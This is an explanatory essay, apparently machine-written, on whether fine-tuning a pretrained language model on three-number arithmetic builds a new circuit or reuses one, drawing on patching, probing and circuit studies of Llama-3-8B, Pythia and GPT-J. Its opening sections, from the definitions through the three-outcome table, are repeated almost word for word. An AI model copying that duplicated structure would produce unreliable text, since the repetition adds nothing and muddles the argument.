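# Does fine-tuning on arithmetic create a new circuit in a pretrained language model, or reuse one that was already present?

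## What would count as a new circuit, and what as a reused one

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Developers first pretrain it on a very large body of writing, and fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller set of examples from one task. Small pretrained models do badly at arithmetic with several numbers, and fine-tuning helps. In *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) studied Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. It answered 59.9% of their two-number questions correctly but only 0.9% of their three-number questions. Two rounds of training on 29,000 three-number questions raised its accuracy on them to 39.7%. After this training, a group of components late in the network affected the model's answers to three-number questions,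 which they had hardly done before.

Fine-tuning may have created a mechanism for three numbers, or it may have only strengthened or connected one that pretraining had already produced. To decide between these, we have to define a mechanism and say when two mechanisms are the same, which is harder than it sounds.

### From "12 + 7 + 5 =" to 24

Nearly all current language models are decoder transformers. Such a model first cuts the text into tokens, pieces that each have an entry in a fixed vocabulary. Tokenizers differ on numbers: Llama-3 usually has one token for a number of up to three digits, while Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B split numbers into single digits, as Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, point out. With one token per number and spaces ignored, the prompt has six tokens: 12, +, 7, +, 5 and =. The model replaces each with a vector, a list of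 some thousands of numbers. That vector is the start of the residual stream at its position, and every later component adds something to it. For the residual stream $h$ at position $t$ after layer $l$, Stolfo and colleagues write

$$h_t^{(l)} = h_t^{(l-1)} + a_t^{(l)} + m_t^{(l)}$$

where $a$ is the output of attention and $m$ the output of the MLP layer. Attention moves information between positions. It consists of several heads, and each head gives weights to the current and earlier positions and copies something over from those with high weight. It only reads backwards, so the position of "7" can receive something from "12" and nothing from "5". The MLP layer transforms the information at one position without looking at any other. After the last layer the model converts the vector at the final position, the "=", into a probability for each token in the vocabulary, and with luck "24" comes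 out on top.

All this happens in a single pass, in which each layer runs once at each position and nothing travels from a later layer back to an earlier one. The model gets another pass only by emitting a token and reading it back in, as it does when it writes out its working. Multi-operand arithmetic here means questions with three or more numbers that the model answers without written steps.

### Taking the network apart

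During fine-tuning on our example, each update changes the weights to make "24" slightly more probable after "12 + 7 + 5 =". A common variant that needs less memory is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For a 1,000 by 1,000 weight matrix, LoRA of rank 8 trains two matrices, 1,000 by 8 and 8 by 1,000, with 16,000 numbers in total, and adds their product to the million frozen weights. The resulting circuit could still be new or reused, because a small addition can change what a component does even when the original weights are frozen.

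A circuit is a subset of a model's components, with the connections between them, that is enough to reproduce the model's behaviour on one task. The components, called nodes, are attention heads and MLP layers. The connections, called edges, carry one component's output to another, for instance from a head that brings "7" to the last position to an MLP layer that uses it there. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) use the example "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which a model should continue with "Mary". To test a proposed circuit, they run the model on that sentence but replace the values on every edge outside the circuit with values from a version in which Mary gives the drink. The circuit passes if the model still prefers "Mary".

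A circuit's faithfulness is how closely it reproduces the whole model's behaviour, but definitions vary. Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, take the prompts that the full model answers correctly and count how many the circuit also answers correctly. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, compare the circuit's score with the model's. If the model scores 50 on some measure and the circuit 45, faithfulness is 90%. When an untuned model is nearly always wrong, the first method has almost no prompts to count, while the second can give a high faithfulness score to a circuit that reproduces the model's wrong answers and may not do addition at all.

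Ablation tests whether a component is necessary by removing its contribution, usually by replacing it with an average. *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023) applies this to a model trained on five-digit addition, averaging out the residual stream one position at a time. It reports that the model doesn't use what it generates at positions 0 to 10 and does the whole calculation in the six positions from 11 to 16.

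Activation patching replaces one internal activation with its value from another run. For example, a researcher might run the model on "12 + 7 =" and store the output of the MLP in layer 20 at the "=", then insert that output at the same place while the model runs on "30 + 8 =". If 19 becomes more probable and 38 less, that MLP carries information about the problem, and the size of the shift is its indirect effect. To find out whether it carries the numbers being added or their sum, Stolfo and colleagues also patch between questions with equal results, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. Patching a component that matters only because it holds the result should have little effect here.

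A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read a quantity off the model's internal vectors. Baeumel and colleagues trained probes on 4,500 two-number sums to read the digits of the result when the model produces the first digit. In Mistral and Gemma, the probe for the last digit never got above 24% accuracy at any layer. In Llama-3, which has to produce all three digits as one token, probes could read all of them. For 12 + 7 + 5, the obvious target is the partial sum, 19, but finding it would show only that the information is present. Tigges and colleagues warn that probing can pick up features that the model never uses.

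### Three outcomes instead of two

The distinction between a new circuit and a reused one is too coarse. If a model gets 12 + 7 right but 12 + 7 + 5 wrong, it may have the right mechanism but too weakly, have the right parts but no connection between them, or lack a part altogether. Fine-tuning could fix any of these problems.

| Outcome | Components | Connections | What the components compute |
|---|---|---|---|
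| Reweighting | The same | The same, some stronger | The same as before, more strongly or precisely |
| Rewiring | The same | New ones, for instance from wherever 19 sits to an existing adder | Each computes what it did before, on new inputs |
| New formation | The same or others | Usually new | Something that no part of the pretrained model computed |

If fine-tuning only reweights existing components, the untuned model already runs a weak version of the three-number calculation. Patching the components that matter after tuning should shift the untuned model's output toward the correct answer, but not far enough. Scaling up those components' outputs without any training should recover some of the gain from fine-tuning.

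Suppose fine-tuning instead rewires existing components. The untuned model might have one component that adds 12 and 7, and a later one that can add 19 and 5 but doesn't receive 19 in a form it can use. Writing 19 into the later component's input by hand should then produce 24. Research on chained facts ("Who is Bob's boss's best friend?") describes this sort of gap. According to *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026), the deeper layers of a standard transformer contain what the second step needs, but they have not been trained to use the intermediate result in the form the shallow layers provide. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports an attempt to help a model chain facts by fine-tuning it to store the first fact in earlier layers than the second. The model still failed, so a model can have both pieces in the right order and be unable to use them together.

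If fine-tuning created a new circuit, supplying 19 by hand does not help the untuned model, because no component there can finish the calculation. A search of the other layers and positions should also find no component that computes what the tuned one does, but that result is only as reliable as the search. I expect a new circuit to be the easiest outcome to claim, because every failed search looks like evidence for it, and the hardest to establish, because a search can miss a component.

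## What would count as a new circuit, and what as a reused one

A language model is pretrained to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples from one task. In *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) tested Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. It correctly answered 59.9% of their two-number arithmetic questions but only 0.9% of their three-number questions. After two rounds of fine-tuning on 29,000 three-number questions, its accuracy on three-number questions rose to 39.7%. A group of components late in the network, which had hardly mattered for these questions before fine-tuning, now affected the answers.

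Fine-tuning may have built a new mechanism for three numbers, or pretraining may have already produced one that was weak or disconnected, and fine-tuning only made the model use it. To decide between these explanations, we have to say what a mechanism is and when two mechanisms are the same, which is harder than it sounds.

### From "12 + 7 + 5 =" to 24

Nearly all current language models are decoder transformers. Such a model first cuts the text into tokens, pieces that each have an entry in a fixed vocabulary. Tokenizers differ on numbers: Llama-3 typically has one token for a three-digit number, while Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B split numbers into single digits, as Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, point out. With one token per number, and spaces ignored, the prompt has six tokens: 12, +, 7, +, 5 and =. The model replaces each with a vector, a list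 of some thousands of numbers. That vector is the start of the residual stream at its position, and every later component adds something to it. For the residual stream $h$ at position $t$ after layer $l$, Stolfo and colleagues write

$$h_t^{(l)} = h_t^{(l-1)} + a_t^{(l)} + m_t^{(l)}$$

where $a$ is the output of attention and $m$ the output of the MLP layer. Attention moves information between positions. It consists of several heads, and each head gives weights to the current and earlier positions and copies something over from those with high weight. It only reads backwards, so the position of "7" can receive something from "12" and nothing from "5". The MLP layer transforms the information at one position without looking at any other. After the last layer the model converts the vector at the final position, the "=", into a probability for each token in the vocabulary, and with luck "24"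 comes out on top.

All of this happens in a single pass, in which each layer runs once at each position and no information moves from a later layer back to an earlier one. The model gets another pass only by emitting a token and taking it as input, as it does when it writes out its working. Here, "multi-operand arithmetic" means questions with three or more numbers that the model answers without written steps.

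### Taking the network apart

During fine-tuning, each update adjusts the weights slightly so that "24" becomes a little more probable after "12 + 7 + 5 =". LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a common variant that uses fewer computing resources. It freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For a weight matrix of 1,000 by 1,000, LoRA of rank 8 trains two thin matrices with a total of 16,000 numbers and adds their product to the million frozen ones. Freezing the original weights doesn't guarantee that the model reuses an existing circuit, because a small addition can still change what a component does.

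A circuit is a subset of a model's components, with the connections between them, that is enough to reproduce the model's behaviour on one task. The components, or nodes, are attention heads and MLP layers. An edge carries one component's output to another, for instance from a head that brings "7" to the last position to an MLP layer that uses it there. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, use the example "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which a model should continue with "Mary". They test a proposed circuit by running the model on that sentence while replacing the values on every edge outside the circuit with values from a version in which Mary gives the drink. The circuit passes if the model still ranks "Mary" above "John".

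A circuit's faithfulness is how closely it reproduces the full model's behaviour, but papers measure this differently. *All for One* (Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues, 2025) takes the prompts that the full model answers correctly and counts how many the circuit also answers correctly. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares the circuit's score on some measure with the model's, so if the model scores 50 and the circuit 45, faithfulness is 90%. The difference matters for an untuned model that is nearly always wrong. The first method then has almost no prompts to use, while the second can give a high score to a circuit that reproduces the model's wrong answers and may not do addition at all.

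Ablation tests whether a component is necessary by removing its contribution, usually by replacing its output with an average. *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023) provides a clear, small example, using a model that adds five-digit numbers. Averaging out the residual stream one position at a time showed that the model does not use what it generates at positions 0 to 10 and does the whole calculation at positions 11 to 16.

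Activation patching replaces one internal activation with its value from another run. For example, a researcher can store the output of the layer 20 MLP at the "=" when the model runs on "12 + 7 =", then insert it at the same place when the model runs on "30 + 8 =". If 19 becomes more probable and 38 less, that layer carries information about the problem, and the size of the shift is its indirect effect. To find out whether a component carries the numbers or their sum, Stolfo and colleagues also patch between questions with equal results, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. Patching a component that matters only because it holds the result should then have little effect.

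A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read a quantity off the model's internal vectors. Baeumel and colleagues trained probes on 4,500 two-number sums to read the digits of the result as the model produces the first digit. In Mistral and Gemma, the probe for the last digit stayed below 24% accuracy at every layer. In Llama-3, which has to emit all three digits as one token, probes could read all three digits. Tigges and colleagues warn that probing can pick up features the model never uses, so a probe that finds the partial sum 19 in 12 + 7 + 5 shows only that the information is present.

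### Three outcomes instead of two

The distinction between new and reused circuits is too coarse to describe everything fine-tuning might change. If a model gets 12 + 7 right but 12 + 7 + 5 wrong, it may have a mechanism that is too weak, have the necessary parts but lack a connection between them, or lack one of the parts. Fine-tuning could fix any of these problems.

| Outcome | Components | Connections | What the components compute |
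|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | The same | The same, some stronger | The same as before, more strongly or precisely |
| Rewiring | The same | New ones, for instance from wherever 19 sits to an existing adder | Each computes what it did before, on new inputs |
| New formation | The same or others | Usually new | Something that no part of the pretrained model computed |

If fine-tuning only reweights an existing circuit, the untuned model already runs a weak version of the three-number calculation. Patching the components that matter after tuning should push the untuned model's output in the right direction, but not far enough. Scaling up those components' outputs without any training should recover some of the gain from fine-tuning.

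If fine-tuning instead rewires existing components, those components should already work in the untuned model when given the right input. Suppose one component adds 12 and 7, and a later one could add 19 and 5 but never receives 19 in a usable form. Writing 19 into the later component's input by hand, in the untuned model, should then produce 24. Research on chained facts ("Who is Bob's boss's best friend?") describes this sort of gap between components. According to *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026), the deeper layers of a standard transformer contain what the second step needs, but have not learned to take the intermediate result as input in the form that the shallow layers give it. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that even when fine-tuning stored the two facts in the right order, with the first in earlier layers than the second, the model still failed to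 chain them.

If fine-tuning created a new circuit, supplying 19 by hand does not help the untuned model, because it has no component that can complete the calculation. A search of the untuned model's other layers and positions should also find no component that computes what the tuned one does. Every search that finds nothing looks like evidence for a new circuit, which makes the claim easy to make, but it is hard to establish because an incomplete search could have missed such a component.

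Published descriptions of fine-tuning don't fit neatly into these three categories. Wang and colleagues argue that earlier studies found mostly reinforcement of existing mechanisms because they chose tasks that the pretrained model could already do. When they fine-tuned models on mathematical tasks that the models initially did poorly, the circuit kept most of its nodes but many of its edges changed. This counts as rewiring only if the nodes kept their functions, which can't be determined by counting nodes and edges.

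*TuCo* (2025) treats the pretrained model as a set of circuits and fine-tuning as adding more circuits to that set. The contribution of tuning at a layer is then the tuned layer's output minus the original layer's output on the same input. One can compute this difference without knowing any of the circuits. But it would also be non-zero if tuning had only doubled the strength of an old circuit, so a non-zero difference doesn't show whether tuning created a new circuit or reused an old one.

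Mixtures are also possible. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) lists three effects of fine-tuning that earlier work has reported: a stronger circuit, a thin wrapper over capabilities that remain in place, and a bypass that leaves the old capability intact. A tuned model might well contain a new mechanism for adding three numbers alongside an intact two-number adder that it never uses for three-number questions.

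### Why a third number is a hard case for reuse

Suppose the pretrained model is computing 12 + 7 + 5 and adds 12 and 7 at the last token, around layer 20, so that the residual stream at the "=" then holds 19. To add the 5 with the same weights, the vector would have to go through layer 20 again, and it can't. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (2025) describes this problem in general form. The most compact way to answer "Who is the best friend of Bob's boss?" is to learn one function and apply it twice, as $f(f(\text{Bob}, \text{boss}), \text{best friend})$. A transformer may instead need two functions, $f_1$ and $f_2$, which are identical except that $f_2$ sits in later layers.

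In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025), Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch to add up to 32 three-digit numbers with no written steps. A one-layer model got 0.1% of the eight-number sums right, while a model that ran a single layer twelve times, feeding its output back in each time, got 99.9%. An ordinary twelve-layer model also solved the task, but with twelve times the parameters. One layer's worth of weights is therefore enough if the network can reuse them, which an ordinary transformer cannot do without written steps. *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (2024) proves that one layer with four heads can add many numbers if it has a scratchpad and a suitable input format. Adding three numbers may not need much depth, however, since an ordinary two-layer model in Saunshi and colleagues' experiment got 85.8%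 of the eight-number sums right.

That leaves an ordinary pretrained model with three ways to do 12 + 7 + 5.

The model can form the partial sum early, at the "7" or soon after, and leave only 19 + 5 for the late adder. Layer 20 can't do both additions, even though it also runs at the position of "7". Attention in each layer reads the previous layer's output, so a 19 that layer 20 made at the "7" would reach the "=" only from layer 21 onwards, too late for the addition there at layer 20. The early sum has to come from weights below the late adder. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* (Lin, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes a twelve-layer GPT-2 that works step by step in this way, trained from scratch on chains of additions and subtractions modulo 23. Patching showed each intermediate result appearing at the end of its step, and the next step using it a little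 deeper in the network. This GPT-2 got 99% on chains one step longer than any in its training. When the steps were in shuffled order, it instead learned a shortcut of chaining the numbers directly, which works as long as only numbers are subtracted. The answer to 12 + 7 + 5 alone cannot reveal whether a model went step by step, because the order of addition makes no difference. A question like (61 - 45) × 45 is more informative.

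If the fine-tuned model computes a partial sum, such as 19, in its early layers, the late adder that uses this sum counts as reused if it handles the computed 19 as well as a 19 from the prompt. The early adder counts as reused only if the pretrained model already had a component that adds in those layers. In that case, fine-tuning has rewired existing components; otherwise, it has combined an old late adder with a new early one.

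The next possibility is a second adder in later layers, so that layer 20 computes 19 and layer 25, for example, adds 5. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) found this kind of duplication in a small transformer that had learned to chain two facts. The lower layers retrieved the first fact, and the upper layers held a second copy of the facts for the second step. The model never learned to chain facts it had only seen singly, even after two million training steps. Their explanation is that nothing in training had put those facts into the upper layers. By analogy, layer 25 can't use an adder in layer 20, so fine-tuning has to train an adder into the later layers unless they already have one. It makes more sense to call this new formation of components that carry out an old algorithm, although it doesn't strictly meet the table's definition of new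 formation, because another part of the pretrained model could already add.

Finally, the model can bring all three numbers to the last token and combine them there. Llama-3-8B seems to do this without arithmetic fine-tuning, and it gets 99.4% of sums of the form A + B + C right. Mamidanna and colleagues stopped its tokens from exchanging information about the particular numbers in the first fifteen of its 32 layers, let the last token read the others in the next two, and blocked it from reading them after that. This stripped-down model kept 99.5% of the full model's correct answers. One important head in those two layers attends to the first number, another to the second and another to the third. So no earlier position needs to hold a partial sum. The experiment doesn't show whether the last token adds all three numbers at once or adds two in one layer and the third in a later one, which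 would again mean a second adder. The stripped-down model also kept 85.4% of the correct two-number additions, so two-number and three-number sums use mostly the same route through the model.

A shared route counts as reuse for attention, but not necessarily for the MLP layers, which must compute a function of three numbers instead of two. If a model uses carries at all, it needs to handle a carry of 2 in 28 + 19 + 17, whereas adding two numbers never produces a carry above 1. Baeumel and colleagues argue that models which write digit by digit estimate each carry from the next column alone. For two numbers, that estimate is ambiguous for one of the 19 possible column sums, which predicts 97.4% accuracy on the first digit; Gemma scored 97.1%. For three numbers, four of the 28 possible sums are ambiguous, which predicts about 93%. A model that extended its two-number method to three numbers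 should therefore become somewhat less accurate. Pythia's score of 0.9% suggests that it isn't extending such a method, although the comparison is loose because its three-number questions mixed all four operations.

### The same layer, different neurons

Whether a circuit counts as new or reused also depends on the level of detail at which it is examined. "The same part" can mean the same layer, attention head, or neuron (a single number in a layer's output). It can also mean the same direction in activation space, which is a fixed pattern across many neurons, such as one that gets stronger as the partial sum grows. Or it can mean the same algorithm, which specifies the steps but not which parts of the model carry them out.

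Stolfo and colleagues give a case where two of these levels disagree. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, they compared arithmetic in digits, arithmetic in number words, questions that only ask for a number from the prompt, and factual questions. Among the late MLP layers at the last token, layer 19 had the largest effect on every one of these tasks. By layer, then, the model uses the same part for all of them. They then ranked the layer's 4,096 neurons by their effect on each task and compared the top 400:

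| Pair of tasks | Shared neurons in the top 400 |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic in digits and in words | 50% |
| Arithmetic and number retrieval | 22–23% |
| Arithmetic and factual questions | 9–10% |
| Two random rankings | 9.8% |

At the level of individual neurons, arithmetic and factual recall overlap no more than expected by chance. The ranking ignores the size of each neuron's effect, as the paper notes, so the percentages are rough, but the contrast with the layer-level result is clear.

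The heads can also change while the algorithm stays the same. Tigges and colleagues followed the Pythia models through pretraining. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head that copied names to the output suddenly stopped doing so, and late in training another head took over producing the next item in a series. In the name task, where they measured the algorithm's steps from checkpoint to checkpoint, those steps stayed stable. The mechanism for that task would therefore count as new if we compared heads, but as reused if we compared algorithms.

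Under all three outcomes, the same MLP layer could therefore be at work before and after fine-tuning on arithmetic. To show reweighting or rewiring, a study has to establish that the layer still turns the same inputs into the same outputs, which requires measuring neurons or directions inside it.

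## What pretrained models already contain for arithmetic

Fine-tuning can reuse only what pretraining left in the model. Most of what researchers know about this comes from studying Llama-3-8B, which rarely makes mistakes when adding two numbers. Some of the evidence comes from probes and similar decoding tools, which show only what information a model holds. The rest comes from interventions such as patching, which can show what the answer depends on.

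### Two numbers, and about 200 neurons per layer

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) traced the circuit that Llama-3-8B uses for prompts such as "226 - 68 =". They report similar results for Llama-3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, and fine-tuned none of these models on arithmetic. They patched each attention head and MLP layer with its value from another random prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how far the probabilities moved from the original answer, 158, towards the other prompt's answer, 38. Few heads mattered, and each one copies information from a single number or operator to the final position. The MLP layers at that position write the answer from about layer 16 onwards, which agrees with the late last-token MLPs that Stolfo and colleagues found for two-number questions.

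To measure faithfulness, they replaced every component outside the circuit with its average over all arithmetic prompts. They then took the correct answer's logit (the raw score a model gives a token before converting scores to probabilities) and divided it by the highest logit of any token. If $NL$ is this ratio, $c$ the circuit, $M$ the whole model and $\emptyset$ the model with every component averaged out, then

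$$F(c) = \frac{NL(c) - NL(\emptyset)}{NL(M) - NL(\emptyset)}$$

The circuit scored 0.96 on average over the four operations. The score compares logits, so it does not mean the circuit alone answers 96% of the questions correctly.

In the late MLP layers, about 200 neurons per layer (roughly 1.5%) are enough for high faithfulness, and the set is partly different for each operation. Most of these neurons respond to a simple numerical pattern. One neuron in layer 24 fires when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Others fire, for example, when the first number is even. The prompt "226 - 68 =" fits several such patterns, and the neurons for each one slightly raise the logit of 158. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", and their automatic procedure matched 91% of the top neurons to at least one pattern. Switching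 off all the neurons for one pattern cut accuracy on prompts that fit it by an average of 29 points, from a baseline of 95%, and cut it less on other prompts.

The study also compared 50 prompts that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong, to see why it sometimes fails. The prompts it got wrong matched more heuristic neurons on average, but those neurons together gave the correct answer slightly less support. So for two-number errors, the parts seem to be present but too weak, which reweighting could fix. The difference in support was small, though, and the comparison didn't cover problems with three numbers.

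### One digit at a time

*Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov et al., 2025) argues that models add numbers using a separate group of neurons for each digit position, which is more structure than a loose collection of patterns. For 347 + 231, one group would handle 7 + 1, another 4 + 3 and another 3 + 2, even when the tokenizer treats 347 as a single token. The paper identifies these groups by scoring each neuron on how well its activity separates sums by their digits at one position.

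They tested a group by replacing its values with those from a different sum. For example, they ran the model on 347 + 231 = 578 but gave the units group its values from 261 + 512 = 773. If that group handles only the units, the answer should become 573. In Llama-3-8B, these swaps produced exactly the intended answer for 51% of addition pairs for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. In Llama-3-70B, the rates were 24%, 15% and 33.5%. These sums involved no carries, which made the positions easier to separate than in ordinary addition.

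The digit groups for addition are also very large, together containing an average of 60.3% of the MLP neurons in a layer of Llama-3-8B, compared with the 1.5% that Nikankin and colleagues needed. Both papers describe the same layers of the same model, so which neurons count as "the arithmetic circuit" depends on how the researcher selects them, and there is no fixed list against which to check a tuned model.

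Baeumel and colleagues then compared the top 100 neurons per layer for addition with those for subtraction. The overlap was 19% for the units digit, 9.2% for the tens and 19.8% for the hundreds, and they correctly conclude that the two operations use mostly distinct neurons. But a layer has over 13,000 neurons, so chance alone would give an overlap below 1%. Addition and subtraction therefore share some of their mechanism.

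Probes can read a number's digits from a language model much more reliably than edits to those digits can change its answer. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2025) trained probes that map each digit to an angle on a circle, so that 9 sits next to 0. The probes recovered every digit of a number with 91% accuracy in Llama-3-8B and 92% in Mistral-7B. Levy and Geva then edited Llama-3-8B's representation of a number by turning one digit halfway round its circle. For example, turning the tens digit in "375 + 0 =" should change the answer to 325. The model gave exactly the intended answer only 10–15% of the time, depending on the digit, and came close about half the time. Replacing the number at random would succeed 0.1% of the time, so the model does use the digit code. Many edits may fail because the model also holds the number in some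 other form, or because it has already passed the number on before the edit at layer 3.

The same paper reports that Llama-3-8B, without fine-tuning, gets about half of sums of seven two-digit numbers right. In a larger test with seven numbers of varying length, most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100, as one would expect if it computes the digits separately and gets one wrong.

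### How the heuristics form during pretraining

Nikankin and colleagues examined published pretraining checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, from step 23,000, the earliest they found with good arithmetic, to the last at step 143,000. The finished model's heuristic neurons appeared gradually over this period. On average across these checkpoints, the ones already present accounted for 79% of the heuristics' contribution, and the rest came from neurons that later dropped out.

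They also looked for an older mechanism that the heuristics might have replaced. At every checkpoint, switching off 25 heuristic neurons per layer, chosen for each prompt, brought accuracy close to zero. An independent second mechanism would have kept some answers correct. A different mechanism could still have produced the first correct answers, before step 23,000.

The mechanism thus persists even as some neurons drop out of it and others join. Tigges and colleagues saw similar turnover among attention heads in smaller Pythia models on other tasks. This turnover happens during ordinary pretraining, without any special training on arithmetic. A change in some of the important neurons after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence, by itself, of a new mechanism.

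### Three numbers in Llama-3-8B

Mamidanna and colleagues built a stripped-down Llama-3-8B in which the last token receives all three numbers of a sum in layers 15 and 16 (counting from zero). They kept the other tokens from sharing information earlier by replacing each token's vector with an average over prompts that have the same token in the same place but different numbers elsewhere. For example, the vector at a "7" still represents a 7 in the middle of a three-number sum but contains nothing about the other two numbers. When they tried four cruder methods, such as copying the token's initial vector forward, the model got no answers right.

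Only a few heads are needed to carry the numbers to the last token. When Mamidanna and colleagues removed 59 of the 64 heads in the two layers, the model still got 95.5% of the sums right. In the intact model, they also stopped the last token from reading the other tokens in one layer at a time. Accuracy fell sharply on every task when they did this at layer 15.

This route depends on the wording of the question. When the prompt is "If you add A to B, you will get", the stripped-down model keeps 99.5% of the full model's correct answers. When the prompt is a word problem in which John has A cookies and Jane has B, it keeps 0.5%, although the full model answers nearly all of those questions correctly. The same arithmetic can therefore require other components when the prompt format changes.

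In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) worked out what ten components of this circuit do, as a reference for grading AI agents on the same task. They chose 99 prompts of the form "A+B+C=" that Llama-3-8B answers correctly, which is why its baseline accuracy is 1.00. The table lists seven of the ten.

| Component | What inspection shows | Accuracy with its output set to zero |
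|---|---|---|
| Layer 16, head 21 | 98% of its attention goes to A | 19.2% |
| Layer 15, head 13 | 88% goes to B | 37.4% |
| Layer 15, head 3 | 84% goes to C | 74.7% |
| Layer 15, head 31 | 51% goes to C, 34% to B | 98.0% |
| Layer 20 MLP | Neither the answer nor a partial sum is clearly readable | 73.7% |
| Layer 29 MLP | The answer is among the top five decoded tokens on 39% of prompts | 100% |
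| Layer 31 MLP | The answer is among the top five on 57% of prompts | 99.0% |

There is good evidence that head 13 in layer 15 carries B. Cutting only its link to B reduced accuracy to 46.5%, while cutting its links to A or C had no effect. When Khan and colleagues replaced the head's value with its value from a prompt with a different B, the model switched to the answer for that B on 47.5% of prompts.

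Decoding can be misleading because a model may not depend on the layers where its answer is easiest to read. Among the late MLP layers, the answer is easiest to decode from layers 29 and 31, but removing either one has little effect. Removing layer 20 has a larger effect, even though nothing recognisable can be decoded from it. One of the AI agents, Gemini-3.1-Pro, got seven of the ten components wrong, often because it assumed that a component helped cause the answer if the answer could be decoded from it.

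Head 31 in layer 15 is a backup route for C. Removing it from the intact model lowers accuracy by two points, but removing it when head 3 is already disabled lowers accuracy from 74.7% to 41.4%. If fine-tuning weakened head 3, patching would show head 31 becoming important, and head 31 would look like a new component even though it already carried C before fine-tuning.

### Partial sums and carries

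If a model solves 6 + 6 + 3 by first adding 6 + 6, the partial sum 12 should be represented somewhere inside it. Polyakov, Hepting and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability Analysis of Arithmetic In-Context Learning in Large Language Models*, looked for partial sums in Pythia-12B, using prompts with a worked example, such as "1 + 3 + 4 = 8. 6 + 6 + 3 =". They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final conversion from vectors to tokens at earlier layers. Partial sums were most readable at the two "=" signs, though only in a minority of prompts.

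Both the sum of the first two numbers and the sum of the last two showed up. A model that adds from left to right doesn't need the sum of the last two, so at least some of these partial sums may be by-products. The authors conclude that the model doesn't use the partial sums from the worked example, because they appear in late layers, after information from the example has moved to the question. They did not change a partial sum in the question itself to see whether the answer changed with it. Their patching experiments, including those on MPT-7B, and their tracing of information flow in OPT-6.7B examine how the worked example affects the answer, so they don't show that either model relies on partial sums.

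Mixed expressions such as 3 + (6 - 2) are a better test than plain sums. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) used them in *Memory or Reasoning?*, mainly with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They scored the connections between the model's components and found that the top 1% of connections recovered 85% of its performance on average. To find out which numbers the model's vectors encoded, they inserted the vectors into a run on "0 + (0 - 0) =" and checked which number the model output. The original numbers were readable at their own positions until around layer 30 of 48. From about layer 31, the intermediate and final results became readable at the last token.

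For one group of expressions, the intermediate result faded in later layers as the final result grew stronger. Li and colleagues interpret this as the model converting the intermediate result into the final one, and report supporting evidence from experiments that knocked out components. If so, the model does two calculations in successive layers at the same position. Other groups followed different patterns.

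*Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* (Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala and colleagues, 2025) reports that intermediate results of three-number expressions can also be decoded in a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, particularly after MLP layers. Swapping parts of the initial vectors of two operators altered the order of operations. This shows where some of the information about order is stored, but it doesn't test whether the model uses the intermediate result. Both this model and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct had been instruction-tuned, meaning trained further to follow requests, so some of what was found in them may not come from pretraining.

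With longer numbers, a model that writes one digit at a time runs through all its layers again for each digit. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-4B on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers and trained probes on its final layer. The probes could decode four quantities from a single vector: the raw sum of the current column (its three digits without any carry), the incoming carry, the correct digit and the digit the model was about to write. They could often decode the correct digit even when the model wrote a wrong one.

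Wen and colleagues propose that these errors arise because the model estimates the value carried into a column with some noise and then rounds it down. In 123 + 392 + 136, for example, the tens digits add up to 14 and the units digits to 11, so the hundreds column receives 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, which rounds down to a carry of 1. If they are right, most errors should be off by one and occur when the true value is close to a whole number, which is what they observed.

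All of this evidence comes from decoding at the last layer, where a carry might be a leftover that no longer affects anything. Checking the probes' readings against each other also corrected some of the model's wrong answers. This confirms that the vectors contain the right values, but it doesn't show that the model uses those values to compute its digits, because the corrections came from the probes.

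### Why success in one model does not prove a dormant circuit in another

None of these results show that Pythia 2.8B, which got 0.9% of its three-number questions right before tuning, contains a weaker version of the mechanism Llama-3-8B uses. Researchers generally look for circuits on prompts that the model gets right, and Mamidanna and colleagues left Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J out of their three-number experiments because both did badly. A larger or better-trained model may have a component that a smaller one never developed.

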